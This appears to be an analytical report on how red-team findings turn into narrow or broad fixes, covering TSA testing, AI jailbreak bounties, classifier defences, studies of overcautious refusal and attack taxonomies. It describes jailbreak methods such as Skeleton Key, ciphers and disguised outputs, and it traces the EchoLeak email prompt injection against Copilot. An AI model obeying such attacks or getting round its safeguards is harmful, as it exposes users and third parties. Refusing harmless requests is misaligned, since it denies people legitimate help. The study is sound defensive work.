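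A second TSA office tested whether screeners followed procedures. After a test, headquarters testers reviewed the correct procedure with the screeners and their supervisors, and the airport received a report. All ten security directors found these reports useful. But headquarters didn't fully analyse the national results to see why screeners failed. If screeners at 50 airports misread the same kind of X-ray image, each airport could retrain its own staff without anyone asking whether the machine or the procedure was at fault. Officials said they had designed the programme to give airports their own data, and they lacked the resources for a national analysis.

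The office's records of why screeners failed were also unreliable. Testers had to attribute each failure to the screener's knowledge, skill or values, and GAO found that they did so inconsistently. If a tester wrongly records "knowledge", the airport will teach the rules again, which won't help a screener who knows the rules but can't recognise a bomb on the screen. A government evaluation had recommended clearer guidance for testers. Managers began writing it, then suspended the work because the testing programme was moving to another office.

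The TSA did better in early 2016, when it analysed results from several testing programmes together and found that X-ray operators had repeatedly struggled to judge certain categories of object. It tried a new procedure in which, among other changes, passengers took electronics larger than a phone out of their bags to make the images clearer. Detection improved in the trial, and the TSA adopted the procedure nationwide. Each test had used a specific scenario, but the new procedure could help with any threat that clutter might hide, including items that no tester had carried.

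A pooled analysis is only as good as its scenarios. GAO found that the office that tests screeners chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement and did not use the TSA's risk assessments, so the tests could include the movie-plot threats that Schneier criticised.

### Microsoft's AI red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. For each attack, the team records the steps needed to reproduce it, the underlying weakness and the possible harm, so in principle each report covers both the instance and its class. As in many conventional tests, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

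One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the server send requests to internal systems. The application's developers updated FFmpeg to fix the known flaw. They also moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. If an attacker finds another way to make FFmpeg send requests, the isolation should still block those requests.

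The class was much harder to identify in another case. A model that could read images usually refused harmful requests that users typed, but often complied when users put the same kind of request in an image as text. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training. That label would fit almost any jailbreak, so the product team can learn little from it about what to change beyond the example it has seen.

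Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that when a prompt produces harmful content, testers have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts might work too. Linde's testers could trace an error to a macro and search for its copies, but a language model has no equivalent line of code to find. Narrow fixes may therefore be common for language models, even among defenders who want to fix the whole class.

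Microsoft partly compensates by testing many attacks. Its PyRIT software can generate variations of a starting prompt and run automated attack strategies. The company also alternated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 language models, much like the repeated attacks that broadened AI agents' patches. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many findings the product teams fixed or how the fixes performed against new variants, so it's unclear how well this works.

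### What AI bounties reward

AI developers also pay outsiders to report attacks, and their rules influence which attacks people look for. Anthropic pays for a report under its ordinary security bounty only if its staff can reproduce the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, including prompt injections. An injection that hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify.

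Such rules screen out vague or unreliable reports, but they can also exclude useful attacks. If an injection works one time in five, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours problems with a specific fix over general weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove. It could encourage narrow fixes no matter how the finder describes the attack.

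OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles through private bounties that mainly reward *universal jailbreaks*. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), which announced rewards of up to $25,000, defines a universal jailbreak as a vulnerability that consistently gets past the model's safety measures across many topics. An earlier test, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

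OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the number of questions to five, and it listed no fixed prize for using several prompts. OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial successes. OpenAI (2026) doubled the top prize to $50,000 in July 2026 and made the programme ongoing.

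Bounties for universal jailbreaks draw researchers away from tricks that work on only one question. A jailbreak that works on every question is more dangerous and more likely to reveal a weakness in the safeguards themselves. But a universal jailbreak prompt is still one instance, and a developer can block it while a reworded version continues to work on all the same questions. Developers could encourage broader fixes by paying the finder again for any variant that beats the repair.

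Attackers also don't have to rely on a single prompt. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest with 339 participants, in which four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a jailbreak that was borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks. That method would work just as well for someone seeking dangerous information, so a programme that pays only for single prompts could miss half of such successes.

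The focus on biology also affects which defences improve. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to developers' investment in a small set of requests. That priority may be sensible, given how much harm a biological weapon could do, but a good result on biology is weak evidence that the model's other safeguards work.

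### Retesting AI safeguards

Developers publish documents about new models, called *system cards*, that describe some of what they do with red-team findings. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure the new model resists them. These regression tests don't measure whether a fix also covers similar attacks, because a model that resists only the rerun jailbreaks would pass.

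A new round of attacks by outsiders is a better test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for several developers. For the institute's work on biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off individual protections during some tests. This kind of access helps testers find which part of the system failed, which they can't tell from a successful prompt alone.

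The institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), reports that the institute found more universal jailbreaks in every round of cyber testing before that model's launch. According to that summary, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks reported, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

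This is what one would expect if the fixes were narrow, but it doesn't prove that they were, because a new jailbreak may exploit a different weakness. To tell the difference, testers would have to publish how each round's attacks relate to earlier ones, and the success rates for variants the developer hadn't seen.

Red teams' repeated success can also hide defenders' progress. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but it also compares two models released six months apart and reports that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. If a defender's aim is to make attacks harder, that is a large improvement, even though the testers jailbroke both models.

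### Whether a demonstration gets results

Exercises may be worthwhile even when they lead to narrow fixes, if a successful attack wins attention and money that an abstract warning wouldn't. Weissman writes that organisations have used penetration tests as "shock therapy" for sceptical managers, but offers no data on how well this works.

Multics is one apparent success. *Lessons for information security from Multics* (2007), a blog post by someone who worked on the system's later security project, credits the tiger team's break-ins with leading to that project. Multics later became the first commercial operating system to earn a B2 rating, a US government security grade that requires penetration testing. The airport findings also drew attention in Congress, where a committee chair asked at a 2019 House hearing why warnings about the TSA's vulnerabilities had been "languishing for years".

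Other demonstrations achieved less. Schell reports that the Air Force cancelled its work on security kernels with $8 million of it completed and about $10 million remaining, even though his team had repeatedly broken into existing systems. Some of those who played down the threat found attacks by a friendly team too hypothetical and wanted examples of enemy agents caught in the act. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had run four rounds of covert tests at the TSA since 2014 and was still reporting "persistent and troubling problems" (DHS OIG, 2019).

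None of these cases compares a demonstration with a written warning about the same weakness, so they can't show how much the demonstration added. A company could measure the effect by randomly choosing which confirmed flaws its red team demonstrates to managers, then comparing how many in each group get a budget and a lasting fix.

Weissman advises testers to confirm most flaws without exploiting them, because building a full attack uses resources that could go into finding more flaws. A dramatic break-in may be the best way to persuade a manager, but engineers designing a broad fix may learn more from ten confirmed flaws with a common cause.

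## How reported jailbreaks become changes to AI models and filters

An AI developer who receives a jailbreak report usually has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can block the prompt's wording, train a separate program to recognise similar prompts or harmful answers, or retrain the model to refuse. These fixes differ in how many variants of the jailbreak they cover, even when they respond to the same report.

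### Filters, classifiers and retraining

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested fixes for six kinds of jailbreak. One of the jailbreaks, Skeleton Key, tells the model to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them, and to begin each answer with the word "Warning".

A *pattern filter* blocks messages that contain certain strings of characters, such as an instruction to begin answers with "Warning". The developer can see exactly what the filter blocks, but a user who asks for "Caution" instead gets through. If the developer adds "Caution" to the filter, requests that use other synonyms still get through.

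A *classifier* is a model that learns from labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. It scores each message, and the system refuses if the score passes a threshold the developer sets. Because the classifier learns features that many examples share, it can catch wording that nobody listed. But the developer has to test it to find out where its boundary between harmful and harmless text lies.

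An input classifier checks only the request, so it has to detect harmful requests however they are disguised. An output classifier checks the answer, which usually contains the harmful content in plain form whatever trick produced it. That makes the content easier to detect, unless the prompt also gets the model to disguise its answer.

*Retraining* changes the model's own behaviour. It could in principle cover the most variants, because a model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer it. If it refused based on the decoded meaning, the disguise wouldn't matter. However, retraining can make the model's other answers worse, because the same network produces them.

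### Six jailbreaks, with one example of each

Peng and colleagues doubted that any fixed defence would hold for long. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples, quickly block the whole class. To test this, they gave defenders one form of each jailbreak and evaluated the defences on an altered form.

| Jailbreak | Form the defender saw | Altered form |
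|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites a request until it works | Adds translation, stray characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Also tells the model to begin with "Understood" |
| Many-shot | Shows the model many examples of harmful answers | Shows it more of them |
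| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as character codes | Writes it in Morse code |

In the main test, the defender received one successful example of each jailbreak. A language model summarised how the example worked and tried to write 1,000 imitations of it, covering a range of harmful requests. The researchers then built five defences from the examples, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts.

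For the pattern filter, another language model wrote a search pattern for each attack. It had up to five tries to match the attack without matching known harmless prompts. The strongest defence was a classifier, which the researchers made by further training Llama Guard 2, an existing input classifier from Meta, on the attacks and harmless prompts.

The other three defences used the same material differently. One was a simpler classifier that worked from numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning. Another showed Llama Guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt it judged. The last added to the user's message whichever safety reminder had worked on the most similar known attack.

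Averaged over three chat models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the seen forms by 99.6 per cent and of the altered forms by 93.6 per cent. The share of the original success that remained was sixteen times as large for the altered forms. If half of all attempts had worked before the fix, about one in 500 would still work in the seen form and one in 31 in the altered form.

The pattern filter also did well on the seen forms, cutting their success more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. This makes sense because a message in Morse code shares almost no characters with the same message in a Caesar cipher. Both defences started from the same examples and imitations, so the concreteness of the examples can't explain why one fix was narrower than the other.

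When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, repeated many times, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time across both forms. With 1,000 imitations per jailbreak, the rate fell to about 1.3 per cent. A single concrete example did lead to a narrower fix here, but the defender could broaden the fix by generating more examples from that example.

Some of the imitations were poor. One was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked for a household device to warn a community about an emergency. A classifier that learns to block such prompts may be reacting to the jailbreak's format rather than to any harm in the request. That helps when attackers reuse the format, but it could also block harmless requests that look similar. The researchers measured how often harmless requests were refused in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which probably contain few requests that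 look like jailbreaks.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing that a jailbreak has worked. Peng and colleagues assumed that checking the model's answers afterwards would reveal this. They acknowledge that rapid response is a poor fit where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because the first successful attacker receives that answer before the developer can respond.

### Jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind

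An altered version of the Skeleton Key jailbreak is still recognisably the same attack. A harder test uses jailbreaks whose methods do not appear in the defender's training examples.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, trained models to reason about how a prompt's purpose might be hidden. They drew up a list of 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing or translating words, from thirteen known jailbreaks. The models first learned to spot these manipulations from worked examples. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, which gave them extra reward for identifying manipulations that weren't on the list.

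After learning from the worked examples alone, a small Qwen model gave in to two familiar jailbreaks 3 and 5 per cent of the time. Four unfamiliar ones succeeded 25 per cent of the time on average, down from 92 per cent with no defence. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 15 per cent. With the extra credit for new manipulations, the main results give an average of 4 per cent. (The step-by-step comparison lists an even lower figure, but it repeats the numbers reported elsewhere for a Llama model, probably by mistake.)

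The worked examples thus produced a fairly narrow fix, and a different way of training broadened it. The choice of examples mattered too. Training on ReNeLLM and an attack that hides requests in program code protected better against unfamiliar jailbreaks than training on PAIR and an attack that reverses text. Pu and colleagues suggest that this is because the first pair more closely resembled the test jailbreaks.

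*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing defenders who have seen an attack with defenders who haven't. The method leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns to turn up or down the output of about a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. Training used only 15 harmful prompts, which the model learned to refuse, and 15 harmless ones, which it learned to answer as before.

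In one version, the 15 harmful prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak. In another, they were jailbreaks written by people. In a third, they were GCG attacks, in which a program searches for a string of odd characters that makes the model comply. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, averaged over five models. The last column covers nine kinds of prompt, including plain harmful requests.

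| Harmful training prompts | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| GCG | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |

Training on equal numbers of all three kinds gave 96.6 per cent, no better than training on one kind. The models seem to have learned to refuse harmful requests in general, probably because the training strengthened a tendency to refuse that they already had.

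Models trained on human-written jailbreaks were better protected against every type of attack than models trained on plain requests. If concrete attacks made this kind of defence narrow, these models should have done worse on unfamiliar attacks. GCG training helped most against GCG itself and reduced protection against human-written jailbreaks and PAIR by about one percentage point each, which could be a small narrowing effect or chance. The models tested had 7 to 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the result may not carry over to those.

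### Drawing the class by harm

A reported bomb-making request written in cipher is an instance of two classes, harmful requests in cipher on any subject and requests for bomb-making help in any form. Blocking ciphers doesn't stop bomb-making requests disguised in other ways, and training the model to recognise bomb-making doesn't stop people using ciphers for other harmful subjects. Peng and colleagues defined their classes by technique. A developer worried about one especially dangerous subject may prefer to define the class by harm, which looks like a smaller problem.

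In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from giving practical help with making a lethal bomb, while leaving everything else alone. They tested commercial models with ordinary safety training, a model retrained on attacks, and several classifiers. Even on this narrow task, every defence had at least one weakness.

Wang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 known attacks covering many harmful subjects, including bombs. The retrained versions resisted all 321 bomb-making jailbreaks in a published collection, as well as the automated attack PAIR, which had drawn 338 suspicious answers from the original model. But a hand-written question about one simple type of bomb, presented as a criminal-justice topic, still worked in 10 to 60 per cent of attempts.

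Wang and colleagues point out that PAIR's prompts closely resemble those in the training set, which explains the good result. The criminal-justice question, by contrast, was barely disguised. Apparently, the models' learned refusals didn't cover that type of bomb. A class defined by harm therefore has uncertain boundaries as well, and an attacker can look for a harmful case near the boundary instead of a new trick.

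The researchers then built their own classifier, which read the request and answer together and worked through a checklist. Volunteers made more than 3,000 attempts to beat it and succeeded with six attacks, which the researchers used to improve its instructions. Even after those changes, one of the 321 jailbreaks that were already public still got past it consistently.

The standard for failure was strict. A model failed if any attack worked, and a classifier failed if stopping an attack meant refusing more than 5 per cent of harmless requests. The attackers could also read the classifiers' instructions, which outsiders normally can't. The study shows that a complete defence isn't easy even for a narrow subject, but a developer might accept some of these failure rates for less dangerous subjects.

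### Attackers who respond to the fix

For most of these results, the researchers did not redesign their attacks to beat the new defence. Peng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who know how the defence works to future research. Pu and colleagues tested existing jailbreak methods, not new ones designed to defeat their training.

Obidov and colleagues attacked the defended model that had been trained on plain requests, letting GCG and PAIR adjust their prompts according to how it responded. On average, 14.8 per cent of these attacks succeeded, compared with 5.3 per cent when the same two methods used fixed prompts. The defence was still a large improvement, since about 41 per cent succeeded against the original models, but testing with fixed prompts alone would have shown only about a third of the success rate that the adjusted prompts achieved.

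*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a defence that doesn't learn from attack examples. A language model turns each request into a structured outline, then rebuilds the request from only that outline. If the rebuilt version is missing something important, the system treats this as a sign that the original was hiding its purpose and blocks the request. A separate check looks for openly harmful meaning.

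Stored PAIR prompts beat this defence 4.9 per cent of the time, and PAIR running live against it succeeded 10 per cent of the time. With roughly a hundred cases in each test, that difference could be due to chance. A stronger method, which generates new prompts from the most successful earlier ones, succeeded 22 per cent of the time. An attacker who could search for the defence's weak points still found them, even though the defence did not rely on a list of known attacks that could be too narrow.

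Adaptive testing has broken many defences that had good published scores. The UK AI Security Institute has also broken the classifiers of leading AI developers.

### Updates to deployed classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude models show how a developer can respond to particular jailbreaks with a broader fix. The original system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from written rules about which content to allow and which to block, so it defined the class of content to block mainly by harm. In tests reported in 2025, the system stopped many kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training data.

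Later testers found ways past the filters. In January 2026, Anthropic sorted their attacks into two groups. In the first, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, such as a computer program, and had the model put them back together. In the second, the attacker got the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier couldn't recognise such an answer because it checked the answer without the request that explained the disguise.

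Anthropic gave a single classifier access to both the request and the answer instead of training the classifiers to recognise those particular codes. The classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. The company used its existing type of input classifier, without special training for the new role. The main change was in the information available to the classifier, and that could help against codes nobody had yet reported. Specific attacks led to this redesign, which counts against the idea that concrete reports necessarily produce narrow fixes.

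The test results favour the new design, but not conclusively. Anthropic counted an attack as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate roughly halved. With so few successes, a difference at least this favourable to the new design would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two were equally strong. The new design also used a larger model to check answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

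The new design cost 50 per cent more to run, so Anthropic developed a cheaper version in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. Participants in its bounty programme found no jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A later version uses signals from inside the protected model as well as the text of the conversation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack, which didn't work on every one of the eight questions. It is hard to say how much of this resistance extends to new methods, since the outside experts' success against the previous version shows that a bounty can miss such methods.

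Another update in 2026 looks narrower, at least as Anthropic described the result. When its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models returned to use that summer, Fable 5 had a new classifier. It blocked "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

Testing the classifier against a technique is better than rerunning a single jailbreak, because a technique can cover many prompts, but it doesn't show users how the classifier performs against related techniques. A company trying to bring a product back has a strong reason to show it has dealt with the known problem, however vividly someone described the attack.

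### Refusals of harmless requests

Broader protection against jailbreaks can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Yin and colleagues measured both for a range of defences on one Qwen model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 59.1% |
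| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 96.4% |

Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. SmoothLLM makes several slightly scrambled copies of each prompt and combines the model's responses. SmoothLLM has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it makes the chatbot useless because 96 per cent of harmless requests are refused.

The figure for Llama Guard 2 may partly reflect how the researchers set it up. Wang and colleagues were able to adjust the same classifier so that it stopped the published bomb-making jailbreaks and refused none of the harmless requests they tested. Those requests came from one of the two sets that Yin and colleagues used.

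Lowering a classifier's threshold for refusal blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Training on more attacks can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues found that a larger share of attack examples made their retrained models more resistant overall but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. When Obidov and colleagues raised the number of training prompts from 30 to 120, the share of attacks refused rose from 96.6 to 99.1 per cent. The share of harmless questions refused because they sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot a goal in football", rose from 10 to 13 per cent.

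Retraining a whole model on a few examples can do much more damage. When Obidov and colleagues tried this with the same 30 prompts, the models refused 96 per cent of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 25 per cent of harmless requests. Their own method blocked about as many attacks and still answered 98 per cent of the harmless requests. The damage therefore came from the retraining method and wasn't necessary for broad protection.

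Some methods reduce both successful jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals. Pu and colleagues trained models to reason about disguises, and the models became better at resisting unfamiliar jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. For a Llama model, the refusal rate on these harmless requests fell from 12 to 7 per cent. A model that can identify why a prompt is dangerous has less need to refuse everything that resembles an attack.

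Anthropic's classifiers have improved in a similar way. The original system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations and required about 24 per cent more computing. The latest version flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a month-long trial. At ten million requests a day, classifier refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000. Anthropic also rebuilt the older design with updated settings, and that version flagged only 0.073 per cent, so most of the reduction didn't come from the new design.

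An average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few users, such as biologists, who may ask a chatbot about viruses or toxins all day when most people never do. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifiers to better distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the change led to 85 per cent fewer biology exchanges in which the system downgraded its service instead of answering normally.

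A reduction that large suggests that the earlier classifiers had been blocking many harmless questions. Fable 5 still restricts requests for professional biology research and drug development, so the restrictions continue to fall heavily on the people with the most legitimate need for detailed answers. IT之家 gives no figure for how the change affected jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made the classifier more accurate or accepted more risk in exchange for fewer refusals.

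## Attack taxonomies as a guide to broader fixes

A defender who has seen one attack has to decide which other attacks belong in the same class. A taxonomy, a published scheme for sorting attacks or weaknesses, provides ready-made classes. For example, a defender who looks up a jailbreak written in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, may find it grouped with jailbreaks in Morse code or rare languages. But different taxonomies can put the same attack in different classes, and each class suggests its own fix.

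### What the categories sort by

CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, sorts by the mistake in the program. A CWE category therefore points towards correcting the code.

ATT&CK, also from MITRE, sorts attacks by what attackers do. A *tactic* is the attacker's goal at some stage of a break-in, such as stealing passwords. A *technique* is a general way of reaching that goal, and a *procedure* is what a particular group did, down to the commands it typed. These categories guide defenders towards watching for the behaviour. MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

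STRIDE, the Microsoft checklist from the threat-modelling experiments, sorts threats by the security property they violate. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The natural response is to protect the property, however an attacker threatens it.

The US standards agency NIST combines several of these principles in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on generative AI first by the attacker's goal: damaging availability, integrity or privacy, or misusing the model. It then sorts them by what the attacker controls, such as the training data or the documents a model reads. Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in those documents, appears under availability,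 integrity and privacy. A defender who looked only at privacy would miss injections that make the system useless or its answers false.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. The current list (OWASP, 2026) mixes methods, results and design choices. Prompt injection is a method, misinformation is a result, and "excessive agency" is the design choice of giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. One attack can easily belong to several entries.

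### One email in three schemes

In 2025 the security company Aim Security reported an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email and files. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker.

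The table places EchoLeak in three schemes and asks whether two other failures would belong to the same class.

| Scheme | Category | Remedy it suggests | Planted text makes Copilot give false bank details | Wrong file permissions expose the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | Injection | Build prompts so that outside text can't act as an instruction | Same class | Different class |
| ATLAS | LLM prompt injection | Detect planted instructions | Same class | Different class |
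| STRIDE | Information disclosure | Stop private data from leaving | Different class | Same class |

A developer who stopped Copilot from loading outside images would block this route for stolen data no matter where the attacker planted the instructions, but the false bank details would still get through. A filter for planted instructions might catch both injections, but it would not fix the file permissions.

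Microsoft's own record classifies the attack by two of these principles at once. The entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, has "Information Disclosure" in its title and lists the weakness as CWE-74, injection in general. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* shows that the record listed the same attack under CWE-77, the narrower category of command injection, until February 2026.

MITRE also has a category for prompt injection, and its advice shows how a classification can mislead. CIRCL's copy of the entry, *CWE-1427*, advises developers to sanitise outside input so that it contains no "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters". That makes sense for database commands, where certain characters have special meanings, but an email to Copilot can contain a malicious instruction in ordinary English. The entry also advises treating outside input as untrusted, which is more useful.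 But Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so labelling the email as untrusted works only if the model acts on the label.

Some records list two weaknesses for one flaw. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a 2026 flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon coding tool, that let an attacker run commands by getting the AI agent to repeat crafted content. Amazon filed it under both operating-system command injection and prompt injection. Both labels are more helpful than one because defenders can see from them that they should check what the agent reads and what the software does with the agent's output.

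### Classifying jailbreaks

In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. *Competing objectives* are conflicts between safety and something else the model has learned to do, such as following instructions. For example, a user can tell the model to start its answer with "Absolutely! Here's", which makes a refusal less likely. *Mismatched generalisation* means the model understands a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover, such as a harmful request in Base64.

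The two explanations suggest different training. For competing objectives, the developer needs to train the model to put safety first when its objectives conflict. For mismatched generalisation, the developer needs refusals to work on every kind of input the model can understand. That range of inputs is huge and grows whenever a model learns another language or code, so a developer may know the cause of a jailbreak and still have no practical way to fix the whole class.

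Researchers still use this division, for example to introduce a new detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). Others have made finer divisions that are easier to turn into tests. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks from a red-teaming contest into seven families. The industry consortium MLCommons uses four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms.

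### One method detected, one box ticked

Defenders commonly use ATT&CK to describe what their security products detect. A product typically contains hundreds of rules that search computer records for suspicious activity, and its maker labels each rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The product "covers" a technique if at least one rule is labeled with it.

One rule from the security company Elastic flags email traffic on port 26, a non-standard port that one family of malware uses. The rule is labeled "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol", a technique that includes many other ways of smuggling data out. The rule would miss the same traffic on port 27, but it is enough for the technique to be marked as covered.

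*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022. Carbon Black covered 55 per cent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, Splunk 52 per cent and Elastic 48 per cent. When the researchers counted only rules that the makers rated high-risk, coverage fell to 25 per cent for Splunk and 26 per cent for Elastic. (Carbon Black had no comparable rating.) Security staff are less likely to act on alerts from lower-rated rules.

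In each product, between 10 and 13 per cent of all techniques had exactly one rule, which is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the techniques the product covered. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, the use of trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. The number of rules is only a rough guide to breadth, since one well-designed rule may catch more attacks than ten rules that each look for a particular file name.

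Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 191 techniques has ten procedures, and a product detects one procedure for each of 100 techniques. The product would cover 52 per cent of techniques but only 5 per cent of procedures. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that customers interpreted 90 per cent coverage as being 90 per cent secure. MITRE itself warns users not to assume that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough.

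The labels are also inconsistent across products. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or hacking groups, for which at least two products had dedicated rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a single technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some of this is reasonable, because two products may detect different things that a hacking group does. But Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule as detecting control of a hacked computer, and Splunk labelled its rule as detecting data theft. A customer comparing the labels would see different gaps in the two products, even though the rules detect almost the same activity.

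*Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) found similar ambiguity when it used language models to judge which techniques appeared in collections of recorded network attacks. For one collection, the models split evenly on 34 techniques, mainly because its labels described whole campaigns rather than individual actions. For two others, the models usually disagreed about techniques that look alike in network traffic.

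A technique can also stay marked as covered while its detection rules catch less. A Carbon Black rule detects attackers using a Windows tool to erase activity logs, but it ignores commands containing certain words because administrators use such commands legitimately. Each such exclusion reduces false alarms but may let an attacker avoid detection. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studies how exclusions build up in Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. It points out that an exclusion matters most when it affects the only rule for a technique, since no other rule can catch what that one ignores.

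AI testing has the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes attacks from all eight of its categories but guarantees coverage of only one mechanism in each, so a benchmark could meet that standard with eight of the seventeen mechanisms. MLCommons states that its coverage of mechanisms is incomplete, but a developer could still advertise a good score as resistance to "all eight categories of jailbreak".

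Narrow detection rules may still do less damage than narrow patches, because defenders need to notice only one of the many steps in a break-in. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) reports an average of 26 techniques per hacking group in ATT&CK, excluding groups with none listed. If a group used ten techniques in one attack and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice the chances aren't independent, since a group that studies one product can avoid many of its rules at once, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it.

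### Siblings, counts and empty categories

The best argument for taxonomies is that they remind defenders of related attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list Base64, simple ciphers, Morse code, swapped synonyms, split words and translation into less common languages as ways to exploit mismatched generalisation. A developer who receives a jailbreak in a Caesar cipher could try all of these before releasing a fix, much as Peng and colleagues tested their defences with Morse code.

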